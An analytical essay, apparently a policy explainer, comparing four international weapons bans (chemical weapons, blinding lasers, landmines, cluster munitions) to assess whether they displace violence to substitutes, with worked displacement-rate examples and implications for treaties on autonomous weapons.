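# Do weapons bans shift violence to other weapons and tactics? Evidence from four bans and what it implies for military AI

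## What the four bans forbid and what displacement means

A weapons ban is a rule of international law under which states give up a means of fighting, in whole or in part. Such bans date back at least to 1868, when governments meeting in St Petersburg renounced small explosive bullets in what many lawyers regard as the first multilateral treaty on a weapon. The record since then is mixed. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, describes some rules that states accepted quickly and mostly kept, others that never came about despite long, well-funded campaigns, and others that won early agreement but proved inadequate in wartime.

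Displacement is violence that moves to another weapon, tactic, target, supplier or actor because a rule has closed off one means. The term comes from criminology, where it described burglars who move to the next street when police guard one. Even when every army obeys a weapons ban, armies may either make do without the banned weapon or replace it with something that hurts as many people. The bans on chemical weapons, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are old enough to check for displacement, and they are the closest available guide to how limits on military AI might fare.

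### The four bans

Rules on a weapon can cover its use, possession, production or transfer, and which of these they cover affects displacement. A state that is allowed to keep a weapon can quickly start using it again, while one that has scrapped its stocks and factories needs longer and has more reason to buy a replacement.

The treaties on poison gas show how much bans can differ in what they forbid. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states first agreed not to fire gas shells at one another. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, objected that people had always called new weapons barbarous and that the weapons had "nevertheless eventually been adopted" (quoted in Watts). Sixteen years later armies were using gas on a large scale. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade only the use of poisonous gases in war. States could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to reply in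 kind, so for them the protocol banned only first use. The United States signed in 1925 but ratified only in 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, bans development, production, stockpiling and transfer as well as use. It also requires members to destroy the chemical weapons they have, and it created a body of inspectors to check. Every major power belongs. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt and North Korea have done neither.

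The ban on blinding lasers is much narrower. It was agreed in 1995 as the fourth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols each restrict a particular kind of weapon. It forbids states to use lasers designed to blind people permanently or to transfer them to anyone, but it does not forbid building or owning them. It also does not ban dazzlers, which are lasers meant to blind people temporarily. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have accepted it, the United States last, in 2009.

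The largest military powers have not joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect in 1999. It outlaws the production, use, storage and transfer of victim-activated anti-personnel mines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. These mines are set off by the person they injure rather than by an operator, so the treaty does not cover charges that a soldier fires by remote control. It also does not cover mines built to stop vehicles. Members have four years to destroy their stocks. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the campaign against mines, 94 members have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines.

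The negotiators got such a broad text partly by going ahead without the countries most likely to resist it. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how Canada and a core of small states moved the talks outside the UN's consensus rules. The United States and Russia came only as observers, China stayed away, and the organisers refused the exceptions the US wanted. None of the three has joined since, nor have India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran or the two Koreas. The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, after five European states on or near Russia's border had left, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Erickson judged, on evidence up to 2017, that many of the powerful states outside the treaty had generally complied with it anyway. That would be an example of stigma, the political and moral cost of using a condemned weapon, restraining states that never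 signed. But Russia has mined Ukraine widely since 2022, so that judgement is now out of date.

Cluster munitions scatter many small explosive submunitions over an area, and some fail to explode and remain dangerous, like mines. The convention text agreed in Dublin (Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008) bans their use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer "under any circumstances", and gives members eight years to destroy their stocks. The definition excludes munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is built to find and attack a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic feature that makes it inoperable once a part such as the battery runs down. Erickson treats this exception as a concession that made the treaty acceptable to states able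 to build such munitions.

The cluster munitions treaty has 112 members, but the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine are not among them. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any member since 2008; the confirmed users between mid-2025 and mid-2026 were Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, none of them members. Lithuania is so far the only state to have left the treaty. The treaty has no inspectors and relies on members to report on themselves. According to the secretariat's background paper, Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026), 60 per cent of members filed their annual report in 2025.

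The great powers have joined the bans on gas, which armies had used and hated, and on a laser weapon in which few had invested much. Several states with the largest armies have not joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, which, like the Chemical Weapons Convention, cover possession as well as use. Any comparison of the four bans has to account for these differences.

### Armed groups and weaker parties

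Only states can join these treaties, but the laws of war also bind armed groups, meaning organised fighting forces that are not states. Article 3 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for civil wars, applies to each party to the fighting. So does customary law, the rules that bind because states follow them as law. Watts cites a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross that, on that basis, extends to civil wars the old prohibition on weapons causing unnecessary suffering.

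Armed groups have no way to consent to a treaty, so they don't face the reporting, deadlines and diplomatic embarrassment that keep governments in line. The cluster treaty tries to address this through its member states. Its preamble resolves that armed groups must never "be permitted to engage in any activity prohibited to a State Party", and its members must pass criminal laws to punish such activity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls on both armed groups and governments to implement the treaty, though only states can ratify it. It is doubtful that these efforts have much effect in the field. Landmine Monitor found armed groups using anti-personnel mines in ten countries whose governments had renounced them, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria.

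Many of these wars are asymmetric conflicts, in which one side, the weaker party, has markedly fewer forces, less money or less technology than the other. The weaker party is often an armed group, but it can also be a small state facing a large neighbour. Unlike an armed group, a small state can sign treaties and leave them. Weaker parties deserve separate treatment because a ban may harm them more, since they may have no alternative to a cheap weapon that a rich army can do without.

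### Where the violence can go

The most obvious form of displacement is switching to a substitute, another weapon that does a similar military job. An army that gives up cluster munitions, for example, may bombard the same area with unitary shells, which carry one charge each. Substitutes must still satisfy the general principles that govern all weapons, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, but Watts considers those principles too vague to restrain states very much.

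Tactics can change while the arsenal stays the same. A commander who is forbidden to mine a valley can send more patrols into it or drive out the people who live there. Researchers who only count weapons would miss the harm of that expulsion. Attackers may also switch targets. A group that loses the means to hit a guarded barracks may attack a market instead.

Supply can also shift when buyers who lose their usual source find another or set up a workshop. Mines Action Canada (2026) describes two recent deals that fit this pattern. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped production, then resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense. Russia fired North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025. None of these countries belongs to the treaty, and wartime demand could explain both deals, so they are not proof that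 the treaty shifted supply.

Lastly, the violence can shift to other actors. A government may destroy its mines while insurgents lay their own, or a treaty member may leave a forbidden strike to an ally that never signed. To prevent this, the cluster munitions treaty forbids its members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what it prohibits, although another article lets them fight alongside non-members. The categories overlap in practice. Fighters who can no longer get factory-made mines and build improvised ones, which are home-made but also set off by the victim, have changed their supplier and, on some definitions, their weapon.

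Displacement is not inevitable. Sometimes a restriction also reduces harm it was not aimed at, an effect called diffusion of benefits. For instance, teams that clear mines under the Ottawa treaty also remove unexploded shells from the same fields.

### The displacement rate

Whether a ban was worth having depends on how much of the harm comes back. Two quantities capture this:

net benefit = harm avoided − harm added by replacements

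displacement rate = harm added by replacements ÷ harm avoided

Suppose a ban prevents 1,000 casualties from the forbidden weapon, but the weapons that replace it cause 300 casualties that would not otherwise have occurred. The displacement rate is 0.3, and there are 700 fewer casualties overall. At a rate of 1, the ban does not reduce total casualties. Above 1, it increases them. If the replacement weapons caused 1,200 additional casualties, for example, there would be 200 more casualties than without the ban. A negative rate means that casualties from other weapons also fell, which is called diffusion of benefits.

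A ban's net benefit equals the harm it avoids times one minus the displacement rate, so the rate alone can mislead. A ban with the same rate of 0.3 that averts only ten casualties from the banned weapon prevents seven casualties on net. If the only states that sign would never have used the weapon, the ban avoids no harm and the rate is undefined.

Results also depend on which harms one counts and over what period. Casualty totals count a blinded soldier the same as a dead soldier or a dead child. Of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties recorded worldwide in 2025, Mines Action Canada attributes 946 to attacks and 117 to remnants of earlier attacks. In Laos, people are still dying from bombs dropped more than fifty years ago. A replacement that kills more people during an attack but leaves no unexploded remnants could therefore look worse than a cluster munition over one year and better over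 thirty.

### The missing comparison

The harder problem is that nobody can directly observe the harm avoided or the harm added. Measuring either would require comparing the war that took place with the same war without the ban, which did not take place. Before-and-after counts are an unreliable substitute because wars also grow and shrink for other reasons.

Suppose that the invented figures above came from a single war. In the year before the ban, the forbidden weapon caused 1,500 casualties and all other weapons 4,000. In the year after, the figures were 500 and 4,300. If the war would otherwise have gone on exactly as before, the rate is 0.3. Small changes to that assumption move it a long way:

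| How the war would have gone without the ban | Harm avoided | Harm added | Displacement rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intense as before | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 700 |
| 10% more intense | 1,150 | −100 | −0.09 | 1,250 |
| 10% less intense | 850 | 700 | 0.82 | 150 |

The observed casualties are the same in all three rows. Changing the guess about the course of the war by a tenth in either direction is enough to make the ban appear either to have had benefits beyond the banned weapon or to have barely worked.

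Actual changes are often far larger than a tenth. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in Myanmar doubled between 2023 and 2024 as the civil war went on. In Syria they rose by more than half in 2025, to 1,602, because the Assad government had fallen and people were walking home across contaminated land. Neither country had joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so neither change reflects a new obligation. Ukraine accounted for at least 927 of the 1,063 cluster munition casualties worldwide in 2025, so the global figure mostly reflects one war between two countries outside the treaty banning those weapons.

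Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem, because states that expect to need a weapon tend not to give it up, so the two groups differed before anyone signed. If stigma also restrains non-members, they no longer show what would have happened without the ban, and the comparison understates its effect. Many casualties also go unreported, and hospital records do not show whether someone hit by a shell would have escaped unhurt if the army had still been free to use the banned weapon.

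### Military AI and three competing views

Two kinds of military AI matter here. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An anti-personnel mine is crudely similar, since no one chooses its victim at the moment it explodes. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. Diplomacy has centred on autonomous weapons. In 2023 the members of the CCW told a group of government experts to work out, by consensus, elements of a possible agreement on them. By September 2026 more than 70 states backed the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

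People who expect little from such an agreement often argue that bans push violence into other weapons, which would put the displacement rate near 1 or above it. Supporters of the existing treaties reply that bans reduce harm overall, because substitutes tend to cost more or endanger bystanders less and because stigma spreads. On their account, the rate is well below 1 and may even be negative. A third view is that states ban only weapons they can replace or never much wanted. If that is right, even a low rate in all four cases would be a poor guide to what happens when a treaty bans a weapon that armies still need.

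## The view that bans push violence into other weapons

An army that can no longer use a banned weapon still has an enemy to stop and the money that the weapon would have cost. People who expect displacement think the army will spend that money on the next best alternative, which many of them say is often worse for everyone nearby. Economists have worked out the reasoning about money, while the claim that replacements do more harm comes mainly from military lawyers and the US government.

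### How an attacker divides a budget

The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler assume that terrorist groups manage scarce people, weapons and money much as firms manage their resources. Enders says in Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that if one type of attack becomes harder or more expensive, "rational terrorists will substitute into other similar types of attacks".

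A small example shows why the meaning of "similar" matters. An attacker has 120 units of resources and two methods, A and B. Each attack takes 10 units, and the attacker carries out six by each method. Then a new rule or defence raises the resources needed for each A attack to 20 units. The same 12 attacks would now take 180 units, so the attacker has to change the plan.

If the two methods are perfect substitutes, the attacker cares only about the total number of attacks. A unit spent on B now buys twice as many attacks as a unit spent on A, so the attacker drops A and carries out 12 attacks by B. An attacker who always splits the budget evenly spends 60 units on each method, which buys three attacks by A and still buys six by B. If each method is useless without the other, as when a bombing needs a diversion, a pair costs 30 units and the attacker can afford four pairs.

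| How the methods relate | Attacks by A | Attacks by B | Total | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cost of A rises | 6 | 6 | 12 | – |
| Perfect substitutes | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Fixed, equal budget shares | 3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Each needs the other | 4 | 4 | 8 | −1 |

The rates in the last column assume that every attack does the same harm. With perfect substitutes, six attacks disappear and six others replace them. When each method needs the other, two attacks by method A and two by method B disappear, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of B to A rises when the resources needed for A increase by one per cent relative to those needed for B. It is infinite for perfect substitutes, one when attackers spend a fixed share of their budget on each method, and zero when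 the methods need each other.

The example also shows that a ban can backfire, with a displacement rate above 1, only if the replacement attacks are more harmful. The attacker could already afford 12 attacks by method B before the cost of A went up, so the increase cannot push the total number of attacks above 12. But suppose an attack by method A hurts 10 people and one by method B hurts 15. With perfect substitutes, the six A attacks that no longer happen would have hurt 60 people and the six extra B attacks hurt 90, so the displacement rate is 90/60, or 1.5.

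A ban works roughly like a price increase for an armed group that has to smuggle a weapon or a state that has to hide one. An army that obeys the ban gives up method A entirely and has 60 units left over. If it spends them all on method B, it can carry out 12 attacks, as in the case of perfect substitutes. If the government spends them on pensions instead, the army stays at six attacks.

Enders concludes that governments should target terrorists' resources rather than particular kinds of attack, and the example supports him. If both methods cost 10 and the budget falls from 120 to 90, the attacker can afford nine attacks in any combination and gains nothing by switching. But the model does not predict how much switching a given restriction will cause. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) tested the model on two decades of attacks and found that some methods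 were substitutes and others complements.

### Lasers that blind and lasers that kill

Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and military lawyer, argued in 2015 that some bans push armies towards deadlier means. *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?*, published in Just Security, starts with a laser that the US Navy had just installed on the USS Ponce for use against aircraft and small boats. An admiral had said that the Navy would honour the law by not aiming it at people to kill them. Dunlap replied that the law does not require this. The 1995 protocol exempts blindness that is a side effect of a laser with another military purpose, and it does not mention lasers that kill. A crew that follows the general laws of war may therefore burn an enemy sailor to death with a laser, but may not use one designed to blind him.

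Dunlap quotes the ICRC's published answer to the question of whether it is better to blind than to kill. The ICRC says that blinding "results in very severe disability and near total dependence on others". Sight provides 80 to 90 per cent of the stimulation people get from their senses, and losing it often leads to severe depression. The ICRC adds that 60 per cent of war casualties survive and eventually recover fully, but nobody would recover from a blinding laser, and no prosthesis can replace sight.

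Dunlap considers this reply insulting to the many blind people who work and live independently, and out of date given advances in treating blindness. He has a point about blind people's lives. But the ICRC's recovery figure weakens his comparison of blinding with death, because the usual alternative to being blinded is a wound from ordinary weapons, which leaves a soldier with a better than even chance of full recovery. Dunlap also assumes that troops would use the laser instead of something lethal. Troops who carried one would presumably keep their rifles, and they might blind people they would otherwise have missed, or blind them first and then shoot them. He cites no battle in which soldiers killed someone because the protocol prevented them from blinding him.

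In a second essay, *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, published by Just Security, Dunlap extends the argument to other bans. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use it to drive an enemy out of a trench. Dunlap contrasts this with how American troops in Iraq in 1991 fitted ploughs to tanks and buried Iraqi infantry alive. This is weak evidence of displacement, because the convention did not take effect until 1997 and Dunlap does not show that the commanders wanted to use tear gas.

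He also discusses "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The Mine Ban Treaty bans them as well as older mines that stay dangerous for decades. Dunlap argues that an air force allowed to scatter smart mines can close an enemy runway temporarily and leave it intact. A treaty member may have to blow up the runway instead, which would prevent relief flights from landing there after the war. Similarly, an army that cannot mine the entrance to a cave may seal the fighters inside or use thermobaric weapons, explosives that are especially lethal in enclosed spaces. These cases are hypothetical, and treaty members have more options than the examples suggest. For example, they may still lay anti-vehicle mines, although an enemy can clear those more quickly when no anti-personnel mines protect them.

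These examples illustrate a more general complaint, that a treaty fixes a judgement about a technology at one moment. Negotiators who had seen only crude mines banned the better ones too. When the United States accepted the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use them in populated areas where it judged that they would cause fewer casualties than the alternatives. Dunlap prefers this approach and gives the example of a biological weapons plant, where fire might destroy germs that an explosion would scatter. A clause like this deals with displacement directly, but it lets the army that wants to use the weapon judge whether the alternatives would cause more casualties.

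Dunlap saw the same danger in the campaign against autonomous weapons and feared that emotion would drive the UN's discussions of them. He wanted states to drop bans on particular technologies and rely on the general principles of the law of war, which Watts considers too vague.

### Cluster munitions and the shells that would replace them

The US government predicts, more specifically, that an army that gives up cluster munitions will have to fire more unitary munitions, or larger ones, to get the same effect, because one cluster munition can hit many targets across a wide area. According to a US State Department web page (2008), cluster munitions often cause "much less collateral damage than unitary weapons" used for the same mission, meaning less unintended harm to civilians and their property. *Cluster Munitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) reports that US officials have also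 suggested that without these weapons most armies would fire more massed artillery and rocket barrages, which would probably destroy more infrastructure. In another statement, quoted by Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the government said that no substitute munitions existed and that some possible alternatives could increase the damage from an attack.

The State Department also argued that a ban would prevent little harm. *Putting the Impact of Cluster Munitions In Context*, a February 2008 white paper from its Bureau of Political-Military Affairs, counted 289 known casualties from unexploded cluster munitions worldwide in 2006. It said that even a generous estimate would not reach 400, out of 5,759 casualties from all explosives left behind by war, or at most 7 per cent. If so little harm is at stake, even a modest increase in unitary fire could cancel the benefit. However, the count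 omits people hit by cluster munitions during attacks, and such people made up the great majority of recorded cluster munition casualties in 2025.

In June 2008 the Pentagon decided that after 2018 US forces would use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their submunitions unexploded, with no waivers. Until then, a senior commander had to approve any use of less reliable ones. In November 2017 the Pentagon abandoned that deadline. Under the new policy, commanders may use the older weapons in extreme situations, and the Pentagon will keep them until it has enough better munitions, with no date set. New purchases must meet the 1 per cent standard or have advanced features that reduce the danger from duds.

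The Pentagon said that getting rid of the old munitions would create "a critical capability gap", as Doubleday (2017) reported in *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*. In its 2017 memorandum, it also blamed years of underfunding replacements, and repeated that using only unitary munitions might cause more collateral damage. For people who hold the displacement view, this is good evidence that substitutes are hard to find, because the richest army in the world failed to replace a weapon in the ten years it gave itself. But the Pentagon had no treaty obligation and could cancel its own deadline, so the episode shows little about what it would have done under a binding ban.

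The government's comparison with unitary weapons also depends on a low failure rate, which its own stock did not have. In a 2015 statement at the UN, quoted in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, the US claimed that cluster munitions "with a low unexploded ordnance rate" cause less collateral damage. Two years later it kept weapons that did not meet its own 1 per cent standard. According to the Congressional Research Service, some manufacturers claim that 2 to 5 per cent of submunitions fail, while mine clearance specialists often report 10 to 30 per cent. American and British forces used between 1.8 and 2 million submunitions in the first three weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A 1 per cent failure rate would leave 18,000 to 20,000 of them unexploded, and a 10 per cent rate would leave 180,000 to 200,000.

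US officials' statements about needing cluster munitions are also in some tension with how often US forces used them. In April 2008 a State Department official said that US forces could not fight without at least the option of using cluster munitions. A month later another said that they had not used any since 2003, although they were fighting in both Iraq and Afghanistan. The two statements are compatible if the weapon matters mainly against large formations, and in 2017 the Pentagon's leaders did point to a possible war with North Korea. Opponents such as Herby and Gabelnick (2024), in *No, NATO doesn’t need to return to failed cluster munitions*, reply that many weapons that are more accurate and reliable have become available since the Cold War. Armies' purchases after giving up cluster munitions are better evidence than either side's predictions.

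### What a ban costs the weaker party

The argument about weaker parties is that a ban takes a cheap weapon from people who cannot afford the alternatives. Suppose a banned weapon costs 10, the nearest lawful replacement costs 40, and two armies each used 12 of the banned weapons to hold 12 stretches of front. One army has a budget of 1,200, so it can hold the same front with replacements for 480 and have 720 left. The other has a budget of 120, so it can hold only three stretches with replacements. It must defend the other nine with troops it may not have, or break the ban.

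Cluster munitions fit this description fairly well. They let a small force take on a larger one, and some consider them an "economy of force" weapon, according to an earlier Congressional Research Service briefing (2008). In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send some to Ukraine, which was fighting a much larger neighbour. But Russia was using cluster munitions too. A ban that both countries obeyed would have protected Ukrainian troops and towns from Russia's, so it would have hurt Ukraine only if Ukraine depended on the weapons more than Russia did.

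Some people who hold this view suspect that strong states condemn whatever threatens them. Dunlap quotes the historian Jonathan Tucker, who wrote that established nations look down on chemical weapons as a "duplicitous use of poison by the weak to defeat the strong". This suspicion may help explain the rules on gas, but it does not fit the treaties on mines and cluster munitions, which the strongest states refused to join.

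Sceptics also object that only responsible states obey bans, so a ban restrains them and no one else. A post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports this objection to the cluster munitions treaty, but also notes that the United States, Britain and Israel have used these weapons since 2000, as have Syria, Sudan and Libya. If responsible states were among the users, a rule that restrained only them would still have prevented some harm, though, as the sceptics argue, it would also have put them at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored it.

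### When the enemy's soldiers are out of reach

The legal philosopher Paul Kahn described how violence can shift to civilians without any ban. *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) argues that soldiers are justified in killing each other because each is a danger to the other, not as a punishment, since most are only following orders. A country that can bomb from a distance without risk to its own troops weakens that justification. It also leaves its enemy with no soldiers to shoot at, so an enemy that wants to keep fighting has a reason to attack civilians, who are easier to reach.

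Kaempf (2013) notes in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* that the United States lost no one in combat in the 1999 war over Kosovo, a sign of how wide the gap had become. A 1997 Pentagon review had predicted that opponents would adapt by using "unconventional approaches to circumvent or undermine our strengths", according to the Middle East Forum's *Asymmetrical Threat Concept and its Reflections on International Security*.

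People can reject Kahn's moral claim and still accept his prediction that the other side will look for softer targets. Armies have always tried to strike without being struck, and many people see nothing wrong with a soldier who kills from safety. The wars that followed only partly support the prediction. Kaempf notes that 4,422 American military personnel had died in Iraq and 1,961 in Afghanistan by August 2012. Once American troops were patrolling on the ground, their enemies could reach them again, and Dunlap puts the number of Americans killed by improvised explosive devices at more than 2,500. Insurgents in both countries killed many civilians, but they also kept attacking soldiers.

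Opponents of weapons bans can use Kahn's argument when a ban takes away a weaker side's means of reaching enemy soldiers, as a ban on mines might. But the argument is about technical superiority, and a ban on an advanced weapon that only the stronger side owns would narrow the gap. If autonomous weapons let rich countries fight without exposing their troops, Kahn's reasoning counts against leaving those weapons unrestricted. It would support leaving them unrestricted if they became cheap enough for the weaker side to depend on them.

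## The view that bans reduce harm overall

Supporters of the existing treaties accept that armies will look for substitutes, but argue that the substitutes do less harm. They also think a ban changes how governments that have not joined it behave. The main proponents are the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for its work towards the Mine Ban Treaty. Political scientists who study norms, including Richard Price and Adam Bower, have supplied much of the theory. The evidence is most extensive for anti-personnel mines.

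### How stigma restrains states outside the treaty

For most of the twentieth century, armies that laid mines did not have to justify using them. Price describes how activists against mines appealed to rules people already accepted, such as the duty to spare civilians, until governments had to show why they needed the weapon. Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* that the resulting treaty influenced even major powers that refused to join. Once most countries have renounced mines, a government that lays them has to answer to its allies and its own public, so it will do so only if it expects a larger military gain. Stigma should therefore prevent the uses that matter least to an army, but fail when a government thinks the country's survival is at stake.

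The best evidence that stigma restrains even countries outside the mine ban treaty is the United States, which never joined. Since the treaty was signed in 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, it has used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones, transferred none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, and spent more than any other country on mine clearance. This restraint may have causes other than stigma. American forces may have had little use for mines in the wars they fought, and the US moratorium on exports dates from 1992, five years before the treaty.

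The effect is weaker elsewhere. Myanmar's army has laid mines every year since Landmine Monitor began reporting in 1999. Stigma also depends on other governments being willing to object, because a government considering mines has less to fear if they stay quiet. Landmine Monitor described other members' public reaction as "relatively muted" when Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty, five European states moved to leave it, and Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines. Mark Hiznay of Human Rights Watch (2025) urged governments to be "loud and clear" in condemning the withdrawals and the attempts at suspension.

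### Stockpiles, trade and production

The treaty also makes mines harder to get. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, a total that did not change between the 2025 and 2026 editions of Landmine Monitor, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Few members have any left to destroy. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks years after their deadlines, and 62 members lawfully keep some mines for training and research. States worldwide still hold millions of mines, according to a UN human rights report described by YubaNet (2026).

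Those 55 million mines are a poor measure of injuries prevented, because many of them might never have left their depots. The clearer benefit is that rearming takes time. At the last count, Finland had kept a little over 12,000 mines. Overton (2026) reports in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* that it now plans to acquire a million, and it must buy or build nearly all of them. While it does so, other governments can object and Finland can reconsider, whereas an army with full depots could lay mines without that delay.

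Legal trade in mines had almost stopped before the recent reversals. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a "virtual end to transfers" as well as a fall in production. The only exceptions in Landmine Monitor's 2025 report were two American transfers to Ukraine, announced in November and December 2024, and Iranian advertisements offering mines for export. Without legal trade, a buyer without a factory must pay a smuggler, make mines at home or use something else, and only the last option gets rid of victim-activated weapons.

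Landmine Monitor's 2025 list of producers names twelve countries, none of them members of the Mine Ban Treaty. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be making or developing mines now. The other eight, including China and Iran, are listed because they have not promised to stop permanently. There are also signs on Ukrainian social media that companies and individuals in Ukraine, which is still a member, are making mines. The decline is real, but two of the four active producers, Russia and Myanmar, are also among the heaviest users and do not need foreign suppliers.

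Armies also lose skills when they stop laying mines. Laying them safely takes specialists, accurate maps, markings and fences, according to Tollefsen and Evans, who head two ICRC units that deal with weapons and the people who use them. They cite an 11-kilometre minefield that Australian troops laid in southern Vietnam. Between 1967 and 1971 its mines killed 55 Australians and wounded about 250, around a tenth of all Australian casualties in that war. An army that has trained its officers for twenty years to hold ground by other means would have to relearn how to lay mines safely. Weapon designers have adapted as well. The PARM NextGen, a recent anti-vehicle mine, does not need anti-personnel mines around it to keep enemy engineers from removing it, which partly answers the worry that anti-vehicle mines are too easy to clear on their own. However, nobody has counted how many armies have retrained,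 so this part of the case rests mostly on plausibility.

The duty to clear mined land prevents injuries, and displacement is hard-pressed to undo that benefit because removing a mine left from an old war doesn't deprive a fighting army of a weapon. Global Rift reports that 99 states had land contaminated by anti-personnel mines in 1999 and 57 in 2024. Members destroyed at least 105,640 mines while clearing land in 2024, according to Landmine Monitor. Progress has since slowed. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the British mine-clearance charity MAG, reports that the area cleared or released as safe fell in 2025 and that at least 65 states and other areas have confirmed or suspected contamination.

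### Injuries after the war

Supporters also argue that mines do a kind of harm that most substitutes do not. A mine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer sets it off, and it stays active after the soldiers have gone home. A large share of the victims in Landmine Monitor's records were hurt long after the fighting ended, often when they returned home, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads*.

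Gary Toombs, who works on mine clearance for the same charity, describes the lawful alternatives to mines in *Why states should remain in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He proposes that armies combine drones, ground sensors, barriers and fast-moving patrols with explosive charges that a soldier sets off by command. The soldier can choose not to set off a charge when a child walks past, and the army can reverse these measures far more easily than it can clear a minefield.

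Suppose a minefield injures 100 people during a one-year war and 20 people a year for 30 years afterwards. Under a ban, the army defends the same ground with operator-controlled charges and extra shelling. These injure 200 people during the war but only one person a year afterwards.

| Period counted | Harm avoided | Harm added | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war only | 100 | 200 | 2.00 |
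| The war and 10 years after it | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| The war and 30 years after it | 700 | 230 | 0.33 |

Anyone who stopped counting at the ceasefire would conclude that the ban had backfired. The middle row also describes a country that removes every mine within ten years, as the treaty requires, which few badly affected countries manage. According to Landmine Monitor, 26 of the 32 members that still have clearance deadlines have been working on clearance for 20 years or more.

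Similar arithmetic applies to cluster munitions. If a munition scatters 100 submunitions and 5 per cent fail, it leaves five duds. Unitary shells with the same failure rate leave one dud for every 20 fired, so an army would have to fire 100 shells in place of each cluster munition to leave as many duds, although each dud shell would be larger. This is a good reply to the American claim that unitary weapons would cause more damage, but only for damage after the war, since the extra shelling would still harm people during it.

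The argument also depends on which substitute the army picks. Anti-vehicle mines are lawful and can stay in the ground as long as the banned kind, and Tollefsen and Evans note that a person can set off some of the more sensitive ones. A drone pilot can spare civilians whom a mine would hit, but can also hunt them. Tollefsen and Evans cite a 2025 Human Rights Watch investigation into Russia's use of drones to attack civilians in the Ukrainian city of Kherson.

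### Whether anti-personnel mines are obsolete

Tollefsen and Evans argued in November 2025 that if armies no longer need mines, they have little reason to replace them with anything harmful. Armies once used anti-personnel mines to steer attackers into artillery fire, to protect anti-vehicle mines and to guard places they could not watch. Now drones, radar and networked sensors leave fewer places unwatched, and commanders can redirect precise weapons as the enemy moves, which they cannot do with a minefield. Attackers can also breach minefields faster, with explosive line charges and remote-controlled machines, while the design of anti-personnel mines has hardly changed since the 1980s.

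Tollefsen and Evans examined analyses by the Russian defence ministry and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment of the first 1,000 days of fighting in Ukraine, and found no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines had given either side a measurable advantage. But they say that reports rarely distinguish anti-personnel from anti-vehicle mines, so an advantage could easily have gone unrecorded.

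Their argument about cost is less convincing. An American artillery shell that scatters anti-personnel mines cost $4,490 in 1985, or about $13,500 in 2025 prices, while a commercial surveillance system costs around $2,000. They concede that the two are not directly comparable. A camera does not stop anyone by itself, and Toombs puts the price of a single mine as low as $3 to $75. As both sources point out, clearance and medical care cost society far more than the mine, but the army that lays it may never pay for either.

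The ICRC officials have a stronger case on "smart" mines, which Charles Dunlap defended as a humane way to close a runway. They cite a US government review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that self-destructing mines failed much more often in the field than tests had suggested. Commanders cannot know which of these mines are still dangerous, and clearance teams must treat every one as live. This is a reason not to call smart mines safe, but it does not prove that they are no better than older mines, because smart mines that usually work would still leave far fewer live mines behind.

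Mines may be less obsolete for weaker parties than for rich armies. Garbino and Anctil Avoine, in *Are landmines legitimate self-defence?*, call them the "poor man's weapon" and say that insurgents in Colombia, Sri Lanka and Iraq have used them against stronger opponents. But they argue that even weak forces are often reluctant to lay mines, because mines injure their own side and enemies can dig them up and reuse them. They also point to a lawful substitute available to poor armies, a directional charge that a soldier fires through a wire. However, someone has to stay and watch the charge, and a small force may be using mines because it has nobody to spare.

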